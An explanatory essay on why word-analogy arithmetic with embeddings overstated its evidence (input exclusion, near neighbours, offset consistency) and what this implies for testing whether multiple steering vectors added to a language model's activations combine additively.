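# What word-analogy failures teach about adding several steering vectors

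## Word analogies, steering vectors and what adding them assumes

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it generates text, to make the text, for example, more polite or less flattering to the user. Researchers now often add several vectors at once, one for each trait they want. They hope that adding the vectors will also add their effects.

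Adding steering vectors resembles earlier arithmetic with word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that language software used to represent words in the early 2010s. In 2013, researchers reported that they could answer questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" by adding and subtracting these embeddings. King minus man plus woman was closest to queen. Later work found this result weaker than it looked, and some of the reasons also apply to steering vectors. Knowing what each method does with its sum helps show which ones.

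### Word embeddings and the offset method

A word embedding is a vector, usually a few hundred numbers long, that a program learns for a word from the words that appear near it in text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two methods for learning such vectors with little computation. One of them, skip-gram, goes through a text word by word and adjusts each word's vector to better predict the neighbouring words. "Coffee" and "tea" have many neighbours in common, so their vectors end up pointing in similar directions, although no one labels them as drinks.

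The usual measure of how similar two vectors are is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths.

An offset is the difference between two vectors, such as Paris minus France. If the relation between a capital and its country corresponds to roughly the same offset everywhere, then adding Paris minus France to Italy should lead to the neighbourhood of Rome. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, writes the general question as "a is to a* as b is to ?". The offset method answers it with

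the word x that has the highest cos(x, b + a* − a).

In the royal example, a is man, a* is woman and b is king. The sum hardly ever equals the vector of an actual word, so the method searches for the closest one. Mikolov and colleagues also removed the three question words from the possible answers before searching, a rule called input exclusion.

To test how far such regularities went, Mikolov and colleagues built a set of questions in 14 categories. It had 8,869 semantic questions, on relations such as capitals, currencies and male and female forms of a noun, and 10,675 grammatical ones, on forms such as plurals, comparatives and past tenses. They wrote lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions, so 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. They counted only exact matches as correct, so a synonym was an error. Their best model, skip-gram vectors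 of 1,000 numbers trained on six billion words of news, scored 65.6%, compared with 24.6% for the best of the older public vectors they tested. On an earlier, purely grammatical test set, their best score was 61%.

They concluded that well-trained vectors could capture "very subtle semantic relationships between words", but their own examples were more mixed. Given the pair copper and Cu, the method correctly returned Zn for zinc and Au for gold, but it returned plutonium for uranium. They also found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Most steering vectors now use the same averaging. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, still count their test set among the two best-known English analogy benchmarks, although Linzen had shown by 2016 that part of the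 accuracy had little to do with the offsets.

In a companion paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) added the vectors of two words, without subtracting any, and looked at the nearest entries. This is closer to what people do with several steering vectors. Vietnam plus capital gave Hanoi first. The four nearest entries for Russian plus river were Moscow, Volga River, upriver and Russia.

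They also had an explanation for why addition should work. In skip-gram, the score that a word with vector v gives to a possible neighbour is a dot product, c · v, where c is a second vector that the program learns for the neighbour. A function named softmax then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. For the sum of two word vectors,

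c · (v + w) = c · v + c · w,

so the scores add exactly. Adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities, up to the rescaling, and a product of two probabilities is high only when neither factor is low. The sum therefore behaves like a logical AND: it favours the neighbours that both words make likely. The argument is sound for skip-gram because a single linear step separates the vector from the score. Nothing in it covers a network with many further steps in between.

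### Building a steering vector and adding it

A current language model also starts with a vector for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, and then changes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, and the running sum that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) credits this view of the model to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, an activation has 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the activation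 into a probability for every possible next token.

Turner and colleagues built each steering vector from two prompts. For example, they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it at the same layer while the model processed an unrelated prompt. The model continued "I hate you because" with an insult when run without the vector, but with the vector it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They cite the word-analogy results as a forerunner of their method.

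Two prompts make for a noisy difference, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one for the answer that shows the behaviour and one for its opposite. A question for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, asked the model whether it consented to a change that would make it use more slang. The steering vector is the mean difference between the activations at the answer letter:

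v = mean over pairs of (activation with the matching answer − activation with the opposite answer)

Because the question is the same on both sides, much of what has nothing to do with the behaviour cancels. Panickssery and colleagues then added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. If h is the activation at the chosen layer and α the coefficient, the steered activation is

h′ = h + αv.

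In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, adding the corrigibility vector with a coefficient of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and a coefficient of −1 lowered it to 0.45. In the same test, adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. So even a single vector needs to be tested to see whether it produces the behavior it is named after.

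The same name can also cover vectors built in different ways. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the text and token positions from which they read the activations, and kept the later steps the same. Averaged over three models, steering succeeded in 48% of cases when they read the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, and in 20% when they averaged over the tokens of an answer that displayed it. The same coefficient can also shift activations by different amounts in different papers. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), a coefficient of 1 moves the activation by the full distance between the two means. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) first rescales the vector to length one, so a coefficient of 1 moves the activation by one unit.

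For several traits the formula becomes

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … , or h + Σ αᵢvᵢ.

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, call this sum the most natural extension of steering to several attributes, and state that it assumes independently extracted vectors can be summed. It is less clear what would justify that assumption. Researchers usually appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that the word-analogy findings probably helped make that idea prominent. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also draws the comparison with word vectors, but concedes that nobody knows precisely why steering works.

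If the effects of steering vectors add, a few measurements are enough to predict the effect of any combination. Ten vectors, each switched on or off, allow 1,024 combinations, but eleven measurements (one for each vector alone and one for the unsteered model) would be enough to predict the other 1,013.

### Three things "the vectors compose" can mean

In the weakest sense, steering vectors compose if they can be added. Any two vectors from the same layer of the same model can be added because they have the same number of entries, and the order of addition does not affect the sum. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes that order does not matter for its summed vectors, all of which it adds at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3. Two vectors of random numbers would also compose in this sense, so this kind of composition gives no information about the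 model.

A stronger meaning is that each direction stays readable, so that an observer can still tell from a later layer that both traits are present after the model has processed the sum. The standard tool for checking this is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover a property from activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued much of the information that activations contain, but they caution that researchers must still consider what they can conclude from the presence of that information. Only readings from later layers test whether the directions stay readable, because at the layer where the vectors are added, a reading along some direction w is w · h + α₁(w · v₁) + α₂(w · v₂), which anyone can work out without running the model.

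A direction that reveals a trait in a model's activations can still have little effect on the output when used for steering. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Frising and Balcells found linear directions for the Big Five, psychology's standard personality dimensions, worked well as probes but less well as steering vectors. Ye and colleagues similarly note that activations taken after a model has already shown a behaviour may reveal that behaviour clearly but be poorly suited to producing it elsewhere.

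The strongest meaning, and the one that users of combined steering usually need, is that the change in behaviour both vectors cause together equals the sum of the changes each causes alone. *PERSONA* (2026) claims roughly this when it says that vector operations "translate to predictable personality modifications". In its test of addition, a model steered with an "outgoing" and a "compassionate" vector filled in a personality questionnaire and scored high on both extraversion and agreeableness. These scores fit the claim, but they would also appear if each vector lost a third of its effect when combined with the other. *SYNC* (2026), by contrast, summarises earlier work on simple combinations as having mixed results, with interference between the vectors.

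### Additivity and the interaction term

Additivity means that the effect of two vectors together equals the sum of their separate effects on a stated scale. Checking it takes four scores on the same prompts: with neither vector, with each alone, and with both. The interaction term is

(score with both) − (score with the first) − (score with the second) + (score with neither).

It is zero if additivity holds. Suppose a judge rates replies from 0 to 10 for politeness and for cheerfulness, and a researcher has one steering vector for each trait.

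| Rating | Neither vector | Polite vector | Cheerful vector | Both vectors | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Cheerfulness | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | −2 |

The two vectors' effects on politeness are additive. The polite vector adds 4 points, the cheerful vector adds 1, and together they add 5. On cheerfulness, the cheerful vector alone adds 4 points and the polite vector adds none, but together they add only 2. This loss of half the cheerful vector's effect is a case of interference. Comparing only the first and fourth columns of scores would miss it, because both ratings go up.

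Whether that comparison is good enough depends on the purpose. Ghasemi and colleagues score combined steering with a "geometric gain" that is positive whenever every target trait improves on the unsteered model, so they would count this case as a success. It is a success for someone who only wants replies with more of both traits, but it doesn't justify using single-vector results to predict how untested combinations will behave.

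The scale needs to be stated because the interaction term depends on it. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time, either of two vectors alone raises the rate to 80%, and both together raise it to about 94%. Adding the two 30-point increases would give 110%, which is impossible, and the interaction term is −16 points. The corresponding odds are 1 to 1, 4 to 1, 4 to 1 and 16 to 1. Each vector multiplies the odds by four, with or without the other, so the interaction term is zero in log-odds. A negative term near the top of a bounded scale may therefore reflect the scale's upper limit rather than interference between the vectors.

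The interaction term is also harder to estimate precisely because it combines four averages. If these are independent and equally uncertain, its standard error is twice that of any one of them. A test may therefore have enough prompts to show that one vector works but far too few to show that two vectors add.

### Where the two settings differ

The analogy test compares b + a* − a with a fixed list of word vectors and returns the closest permitted word, so an inaccurate sum still counts as fully correct if no other permitted word is closer than the right one. Steering has no such list to correct an inaccurate sum, which goes on into the remaining layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds its vector at layer 40 because half the network can still act on it from there. Those layers are nonlinear, so what a layer does with one vector can depend on whether another is present. If they were linear,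 any score that is a linear function of their output would have an interaction term of exactly zero, just as the scores in skip-gram add.

The other difference is the output. An analogy question has a one-word answer that is either right or wrong. A steered model generates text token by token, with each token becoming part of the input for the next and the steering vector usually added again at each position. An early change in wording can therefore change the rest of the reply, and a person or a second model then has to judge how much of a trait the text shows. Panickssery and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10, and found that large coefficients degraded the text. Each added vector pushes the activation further from its unsteered value, so a pair of vectors can score badly either because the traits conflict or because the total push is too large.

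## How close neighbours and excluded inputs inflated analogy accuracy

The offset method can answer an analogy correctly even when the offset from a to a* points the wrong way. The sum b + a* − a starts from b, so the method can return the right word, b*, if b* is already the closest word to b. Researchers took a correct answer as evidence that the offset from a to a* also leads from b to b*.

### Scores without the offset

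Linzen measured how much this matters by answering the same questions with simpler baselines. One ignores the example pair and returns the word closest to b. Another returns the word closest to b + a*, without subtracting a. A third subtracts the offset instead of adding it, and returns the word closest to b − (a* − a). All three still exclude the input words, so none can return a, a* or b.

Linzen tested three sets of skip-gram vectors on analogy questions from the 14 categories of Mikolov and colleagues. All three sets were trained on the same British web pages and English Wikipedia articles, and differed only in the window, the number of words on each side that count as a word's neighbours in training.

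| Window | Offset method | Closest to b + a* | Closest to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The offset method beat both baselines with all three sets of vectors, so the offsets did contribute. Still, a method that ignores the example pair got about a quarter of the questions right with the two wider windows, where random guessing from a large vocabulary would get almost none. With the two-word window, the offset method had its lowest accuracy but its largest lead over the baselines. Ranking the sets by accuracy alone would therefore put the two-word vectors last, although they give the most evidence of consistent offsets.

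The averages hide large differences between categories. For plurals, with the five-word window, the word closest to b was the right answer 70% of the time. The nearest word to "banana", for example, tends to be "bananas". Even the backwards offset, which should lead away from the plural, was right 45% of the time. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) points out that the offset method improved on the 70% by only about ten percentage points. A high score on plurals therefore mostly reflects within-pair similarity, meaning how close the two words of a pair already are without the offset. Similarly, a steered model can score high on a trait that it already showed without steering. The baselines did poorly on superlatives (bad and worst), so a correct answer there is better evidence for the offset.

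Linzen also reversed the questions, so that "debug is to debugging as scream is to ?" became "debugging is to debug as screaming is to ?". The reversed question uses the same offset with the opposite sign, so if the method measured only the consistency of offsets, accuracy should be the same in both directions. Instead, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. It fell from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states, and from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals and their countries.

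The drop for cities arises partly because many cities share a state, so "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to ?" has several reasonable answers, but the test counts only one as correct. Linzen adds that the offsets of different city–state pairs are unlikely to be identical when so many cities map to one state. Neither point explains the drop for capitals, which match their countries one to one. Close neighbours probably explain that drop, since the closest word to a capital may well be its country, while the closest word to a country may be another country. Consistent with this, the categories where reversal hurt the offset method most were largely those where it also hurt the nearest-neighbour baseline, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 14 categories.

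### A harder test set

Mikolov and colleagues' questions became known as the Google analogy test set, and some embeddings answered 80% of them correctly. That score depends heavily on which relations the set contains. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) note in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* that two categories testing capitals and countries make up 57% of the semantic questions. They also cite earlier results in which accuracy ranged from 11% in one category to 99% in another.

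Gladkova and colleagues built a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set or BATS. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, ten relations from each of four types:

- inflections, such as follow and follows
- derivations, which form a new word, such as bake and baker
- lexicographic relations, such as the synonyms sofa and couch or the opposites clean and dirty
- encyclopedic relations, such as Athens and Greece or dog and bark

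Combining each word pair in BATS with the 49 others in its relation gives about 98,000 questions. BATS accepts more than one answer where several are reasonable, so both "mammal" and "canine" count for "dog".

Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe vectors on about five billion words. GloVe is a widely used alternative to skip-gram that learns from how often words occur near each other. The vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. A second model, built by compressing a table of word counts, scored 49.9% and 15.9% on the same two sets. Inflections remained the easiest type. Only three of the ten derivational relations reached 20%, which surprised the researchers because these relations, like inflections, are regular and have a visible suffix or prefix.

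A typical error was to answer "cherry is to red as potato is to ?" with "potatoes". Gladkova and colleagues suggested excluding other forms of the question words as well. That would raise the score, but only by removing more of b's close neighbours by hand.

Rogers and colleagues then used BATS to test whether accuracy depends on how close the words are. They sorted the questions by word similarity and found that the offset method did best when b* was close to b, with both GloVe and skip-gram vectors. In nearly 40% of the questions it answered correctly, b* was among the ten words nearest to b. Among the questions with low accuracy, over 40% had an answer more than 90 places away from b. This pattern fits the gap in accuracy between inflections (59%) and derivations (8%), since a derived word such as "happiness" is a different part of speech from "happy" and appears near different words in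 text.

They also gave the method ten different example pairs for one question whose answer was "remarry". It answered correctly when given "apply" and "reapply". The other nine pairs, including "tell" and "retell" and "appear" and "reappear", produced "fiancée", "betrothed", "eloped", "marries" or "marrying", all of which are close to "marry". The offset changed which neighbour came first, but it rarely led to the right word.

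### What goes into an analogy score

A little algebra shows why neighbours matter so much. As Linzen recounts, Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the offset method amounts to adding and subtracting similarities. If all word vectors have length 1, it returns the word x with the highest

cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a).

The offset method looks for a word that is similar to b, similar to a* and different from a. A word can score well just by being similar to b. Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying and dividing the similarities instead of adding and subtracting them, which keeps one large term from dominating. In Linzen's test, this raised accuracy by three percentage points.

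Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split the score in a way that isolates the part due to the offsets. Write o_a for the example offset a* − a, and o_b for the offset that the method would need, b* − b. The length of the sum is the same whichever word one compares it with, so for word vectors of length 1 the ranking depends only on the dot product:

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · b*.

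Replacing the last b* with b + o_b gives

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b.

The term b · b* is the within-pair similarity. The term o_a · o_b measures how well the two offsets agree, which is what the test was designed to detect. The remaining term, o_a · b, does not contain b*, so it adds the same amount to every candidate and does not affect which one is chosen.

A small example shows a wrong offset producing a right answer. Suppose three words have these vectors of length 1:

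- banana: (1, 0, 0)
- bananas: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- mango: (0.6, 0, 0.8)

The offset from banana to bananas is (−0.2, 0.6, 0). Suppose the example pair, dog and dogs, has the offset (0.1, −0.3, 0), which points in the opposite direction and is half as long. Adding this offset to banana gives (1.1, −0.3, 0), whose dot products with the three words split up as follows.

| Candidate | Similarity to banana | Agreement of offsets | Same for all | Total |
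|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| bananas | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| mango | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

Banana comes first, but it is an input, so the method excludes it and returns bananas. This answer counts as correct even though the offset lowered its score. The offset can still affect the result, since mango would come first, by 0.72 to 0.60, if the offset were twice as long.

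Fournier and colleagues computed these terms for all 40 BATS relations, using skip-gram vectors that Mikolov and colleagues had trained on Google News. The within-pair similarity was the largest term. The agreement between offsets was positive for every relation, but almost always smaller. This fits an earlier result from Levy and Goldberg, who found that the method failed on analogies it otherwise solved when they chose the answer by the direction of the offset alone.

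However, some closeness is expected. If Paris and France differ mainly in that one is a capital and the other a country, they should be similar in all other respects. Fournier and colleagues accept this point, which Levy and Goldberg made, but object that two words can be close for many reasons, so a test that mostly measures closeness can't show that the vectors encode a particular relation.

The confusion also affects theories of why word arithmetic works. Allen and Hospedales (2019) proposed that king − man + woman gives queen because "king" and "woman" appear together among the same surrounding words as "man" and "queen" do. Fournier and Dunbar tested this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021). Only 16% of the word pairs that the theory needs for BATS occurred within the same five-word window, yet vectors trained on that text with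 that window did about as well as expected on the test. For the pairs that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all of the roughly 100 million possible partners by how closely their surrounding words matched. The partner that the theory predicts typically ranked in the millions. They warn that theories built to explain success on the analogy test may explain something of secondary interest, because the offsets' direction plays only a small part in that success.

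### Letting the method return the question words

Linzen also ran the offset method without excluding the input words. The word closest to the sum was then b in 93% of cases, a* in 5%, and never a.

The decomposition shows what it would take for b* to rank above b. For vectors of length 1, the sum must have a larger dot product with b* than with b, so

(b + o_a) · o_b > 0.

Since b · o_b equals b · b* − 1, this is the same as

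o_a · o_b > 1 − b · b*.

The sum is closer to b* than to b only if the agreement between the offsets outweighs the distance between b and b*. The squared length of o_b is 2(1 − b · b*), so if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must be greater than 0.5, which puts them less than 60 degrees apart. In the Google News vectors, the average cosine between two offsets of the same relation was about 0.3 for inflections and 0.2 or less for the other three types, so the sum usually stays closer to b.

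Rogers and colleagues instead thought that a* and a are often so similar that their difference is close to zero and hardly moves the sum away from b. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, suggested the same. Fournier and colleagues disagreed, because the offset from b to b* is long enough to reach b*, so a similarly long offset from a to a* should be too. They found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The 60-degree condition supports their view, since it holds for equally long offsets of any length, and the example offset fails it because it points in the wrong direction.

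Accuracy falls steeply once the question words are allowed as answers. Schluter tested public GloVe vectors on the Google set. With 300 numbers per word, accuracy dropped from 72% to 19%, and on an older set of purely grammatical questions it dropped from 62% to 12%. When the method returned a question word, that word was b 99% of the time. With 50 numbers per word, accuracy dropped only from 46% to 30%, so the shorter vectors scored much worse than the longer ones when question words were excluded, but better when those words were allowed.

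*Fair Is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2020) reports a similar drop for the Google News vectors, from 71% to 21% averaged over the categories of the Google set. Accuracy with Levy and Goldberg's multiplication method fell less, from 73% to 45%.

Fournier and colleagues made the comparison on BATS for six embeddings. Two of these, dict2vec and Numberbatch, were trained using outside knowledge about word meanings. Two others are the vectors that represent each token before the first layer of the language models BERT and GPT-2.

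| Embedding | Inflections, inputs excluded | Inflections, inputs allowed | Encyclopedic, inputs excluded | Encyclopedic, inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (skip-gram) | 68.6% | 9.9% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| GloVe | 64.5% | 22.4% | 28.1% | 12.2% |
| dict2vec | 50.3% | 0.1% | 16.2% | 5.0% |
| Numberbatch | 36.0% | 22.6% | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| BERT | 56.8% | 1.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-2 | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 5.0% |

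When question words were allowed as answers, every embedding lost accuracy on inflections, and most lost nearly all of it. On derivations, word2vec fell from 15.8% to 0.5%, while BERT and GPT-2 kept more than two thirds of their scores. Four of the six embeddings did slightly better on the encyclopedic analogies with question words allowed. This is surprising because excluding those words could not lower a score if it removed only wrong answers.

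### When exclusion removes the right answer

The rule sometimes removes right answers too. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to ?". The answer is "white", but the method can't return it because it is one of the question words. The same happens in BATS with countries that share a language and with animals that share a kind of shelter or a name for their young. If ten of the 50 pairs in a colour relation ended in "white", nine of the 49 questions about sugar would be impossible to answer correctly. Rogers and colleagues noticed the effect because accuracy generally rose with the similarity between a* and b* but dropped when the two were almost identical. In many of those questions, a* and b* were the same word.

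These questions become answerable when the question words are allowed as answers, but the arithmetic favours the right answer for reasons that have little to do with colour. In sugar + white − snow, the vectors for sugar and snow are fairly similar, so they partly cancel and leave a result close to white. Likewise, Peru + Spanish − Bolivia should end up near Spanish because Peru and Bolivia are similar. The method would be just as likely to return "Spanish" if the question were about Brazil, where the main language is Portuguese.

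Shared answers probably account for a good part of the encyclopedic scores that hold steady or rise. Rogers and colleagues found that a* came first for somewhat under 30% of encyclopedic questions, which is enough to allow a score of 20%. Some lexicographic relations also have shared answers, since plums and peaches are both fruit, and there too the scores of Numberbatch, BERT and GPT-2 rose slightly, though none got above 2%.

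But shared answers can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe and dict2vec faced the same encyclopedic questions and lost more than half their accuracy. When input words are allowed as answers, an embedding gains accuracy on questions where it correctly returns a*, and loses accuracy on other questions that it had been getting right with the help of exclusion. For word2vec, the gains and losses balance. Fournier and colleagues averaged the scores over all ten encyclopedic relations, so their figures don't show the two effects separately. Scoring the questions with shared answers on their own would distinguish them. Without that breakdown, word2vec's steady 20% isn't evidence that its encyclopedic offsets are reliable.

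### Man is to doctor as woman is to what?

The best-known consequence of input exclusion concerns gender bias. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used analogies to show that word embeddings contain gender stereotypes. They asked people to judge which analogies were stereotypes, giving "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as an example. Many later papers and popular articles repeated such analogies.

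Nissim and colleagues ran these questions on the Google News vectors with and without input exclusion.

| Question | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to ? | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The unbiased answer to the first question is arguably "doctor", but the usual software can't return it, whatever the vectors contain. It returns another word instead, and because the sum lies in a region of medical and female words, that word is likely to look like a stereotype. For "she", "nurse" ranks first among the remaining words. But "doctor" is closer to the sum, so the result does not show that the embedding replaces doctors with nurses when the person is a woman.

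The cancellation is the same as with sugar and snow. Man and woman have similar vectors, so woman + doctor − man stays close to doctor. Doctor is a* in this question, and Nissim and colleagues report that a* was also the word returned most often on the Google set, whereas Linzen, Schluter, and Rogers and colleagues all found that it was b. The order in which the question is written may explain the difference. Exchanging a* and b turns "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" into "man is to woman as doctor is to ?" and leaves the sum unchanged.

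Bolukbasi and colleagues designed another formula, which searches for pairs of words whose offset points the same way as the offset between "she" and "he". It considers only pairs that are close to each other. Pairing "doctor" with itself gives an offset of zero and a score of zero, so the formula almost never returns the original word, even without an explicit rule. The 2019 preprint of *Fair is Better than Sensational* shows that the formula's answer for "woman" and "doctor" changes between "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" and "doctors" depending on the size of the vocabulary and on how close the two words must be. Bolukbasi and colleagues used only the 50,000 most frequent words, which left out "gynecologist", the 51,839th.

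Choosing which answers to report adds another source of error. Nissim and colleagues re-examined a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious stereotypes. In the first version, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally asked one question in the wrong direction, yet they still found a word lower on the ranked list of answers that seemed to confirm the bias they expected. Nissim and colleagues then tried to reproduce the corrected version with the offset method. In five of its six examples, a word from the question ranked above the reported word. In a later version with new examples, one reported word had an average rank of 7,172.

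Nissim and colleagues say that embeddings encode human biases and that other methods detect them better. They object to using analogies as evidence of bias, because the rule excluded the unbiased answer in advance.

### People exclude the question words too

Input exclusion has a reasonable defence. An analogy normally has four different terms, as every question in the Google set does, so someone who reads "man is to king as woman is to ?" will not answer "woman" or "king". On this view, the rule only gives the program information that any person taking the test already has.

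Linzen grants that anyone who understands the task would exclude the question words. Building that rule into the program may well improve its answers, but it also seems to make success weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged. The sum usually lies closest to a word that the rule forbids, and without the rule, accuracy on the Google set falls from about 70% to about 20%. A person who rules out "banana" still has to use the relation to choose among the remaining words, whereas for plurals the program can pick the nearest remaining word and be correct 70% of the time without using the relation.

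The defence of excluding input words is stronger if the aim is only to get answers. A program that completes lists of plurals can use whatever rule makes it more accurate. Even then, the rule needs exceptions, because the correct answer is sometimes an input word. Nissim and colleagues point out that the past tense of "split" is "split", that Singapore is the capital of Singapore, and that silver is a correct answer to "silver is to gold as bronze is to ?".

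A solver can also learn from examples to avoid the question words. Rogers and colleagues tested LRCos, a method Drozd and colleagues introduced in 2016. From a list of pairs such as brother and sister or husband and wife, it trains a classifier to recognise the kind of word that belongs in second place. It then looks for the word closest to "king" that the classifier accepts as female. The classifier rejects "king" itself, so the method needs no separate rule to exclude it. LRCos was considerably more accurate than the offset method on BATS, and it was just as accurate when it was allowed to return the question words. The vectors therefore held information about these relations that the offset method had missed. Like the offset method, however, LRCos was more accurate when the right answer was close to b, and it works only for relations whose answers form a recognisable class, which rules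 out most synonyms.

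## What a consistent offset is, and what averaging hides

The analogy test is flawed, but the pairs of a relation may still differ in the same direction. Paris minus France could point roughly the same way as Beijing minus China, even if Beijing scores well on the test mostly because it is close to China. Fournier and colleagues therefore measured the directions of the offsets themselves, without using them to predict an answer word. Their method also applies to steering vectors. Most of these are averages of offsets, and an average has a direction whether or not the offsets in it point the same way.

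### Parallel offsets and matched pairs

Fournier and colleagues first scale every offset to length 1, so that only its direction counts. For a relation with N word pairs and scaled offsets o₁, o₂, …, the offset concentration C is the average similarity between two different offsets:

C = (1 / (N(N − 1))) × sum of oᵢ · oⱼ over all i ≠ j

It equals 1 if all the offsets point the same way, and is close to 0 if they are unrelated.

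A positive concentration does not yet show that the vectors encode a relation. Country names appear in similar texts, so their vectors lie in one region of the space, and the vectors of capitals lie in another. Any arrow from the first region to the second then points roughly the same way, including the arrow from France to Beijing. Suppose four words have these positions:

- France: (0, 1)
- China: (0, −1)
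- Paris: (10, −1)
- Beijing: (10, 1)

The offset from France to Paris is (10, −2) and the offset from China to Beijing is (10, 2). Their cosine similarity is 0.92, yet adding the Chinese offset to France gives (10, 3), which is closer to Beijing than to Paris. The high similarity comes entirely from the distance between the region of countries and the region of capitals. If those regions were 2 units apart instead of 10, the two offsets would be at right angles.

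Pairing consistency corrects for this by comparing the true pairs with mismatched ones:

1. Compute the similarity between every two offsets of the true pairs. Fifty pairs give 1,225 similarities.
2. Keep the start words in place, shuffle the end words so that none keeps its true partner, and compute the same similarities for the mismatched offsets.
3. Calculate how often a similarity picked at random from the true set is higher than one picked from the shuffled set.
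4. Repeat with 50 different shuffles and average the results.

The score is 0.5 if the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 if every true similarity exceeds every shuffled one. In the example above, shuffling produces two offsets of (10, 0), which are perfectly parallel, so the true pairs would score 0.

For the Google News vectors, Fournier and colleagues obtained the following averages over the ten BATS relations of each type.

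| Type of relation | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflections pass the test clearly, and derivations pass it moderately well. The encyclopedic relations have a higher concentration than the derivations, but shuffling the pairs preserves 86% of that concentration, so most of the parallelism comes from the positions of the two word classes. Fournier and colleagues also combined start words from one encyclopedic relation with end words from another, and these meaningless pairs had a concentration of 0.260, higher than the true pairs. With random start words, the concentration was still 0.204. It fell to zero only when both words of each pair were random.

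Fournier and colleagues conclude that several popular embeddings do encode linguistic regularities and that the analogy test measures them badly. Their results support this well for grammar but less well for meaning. For semantic relations in the Google News vectors, offsets from true word pairs are more similar than offsets from shuffled pairs only 54 to 56 times in 100. Numberbatch did better on encyclopedic relations, with a pairing consistency of 0.674. It also had the highest pairing consistency for inflections, 0.924, but was only about half as accurate as the Google News vectors on inflectional analogies, so choosing between the two by analogy accuracy would favor the one with less consistent offsets.

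Pairing consistency measures how often true pairs do better, not by how much, so it can be high even when the offsets are far from parallel. An average similarity of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. The offset from one singular noun to its plural therefore helps predict the offset for another noun, but only roughly.

### When offsets should form parallelograms

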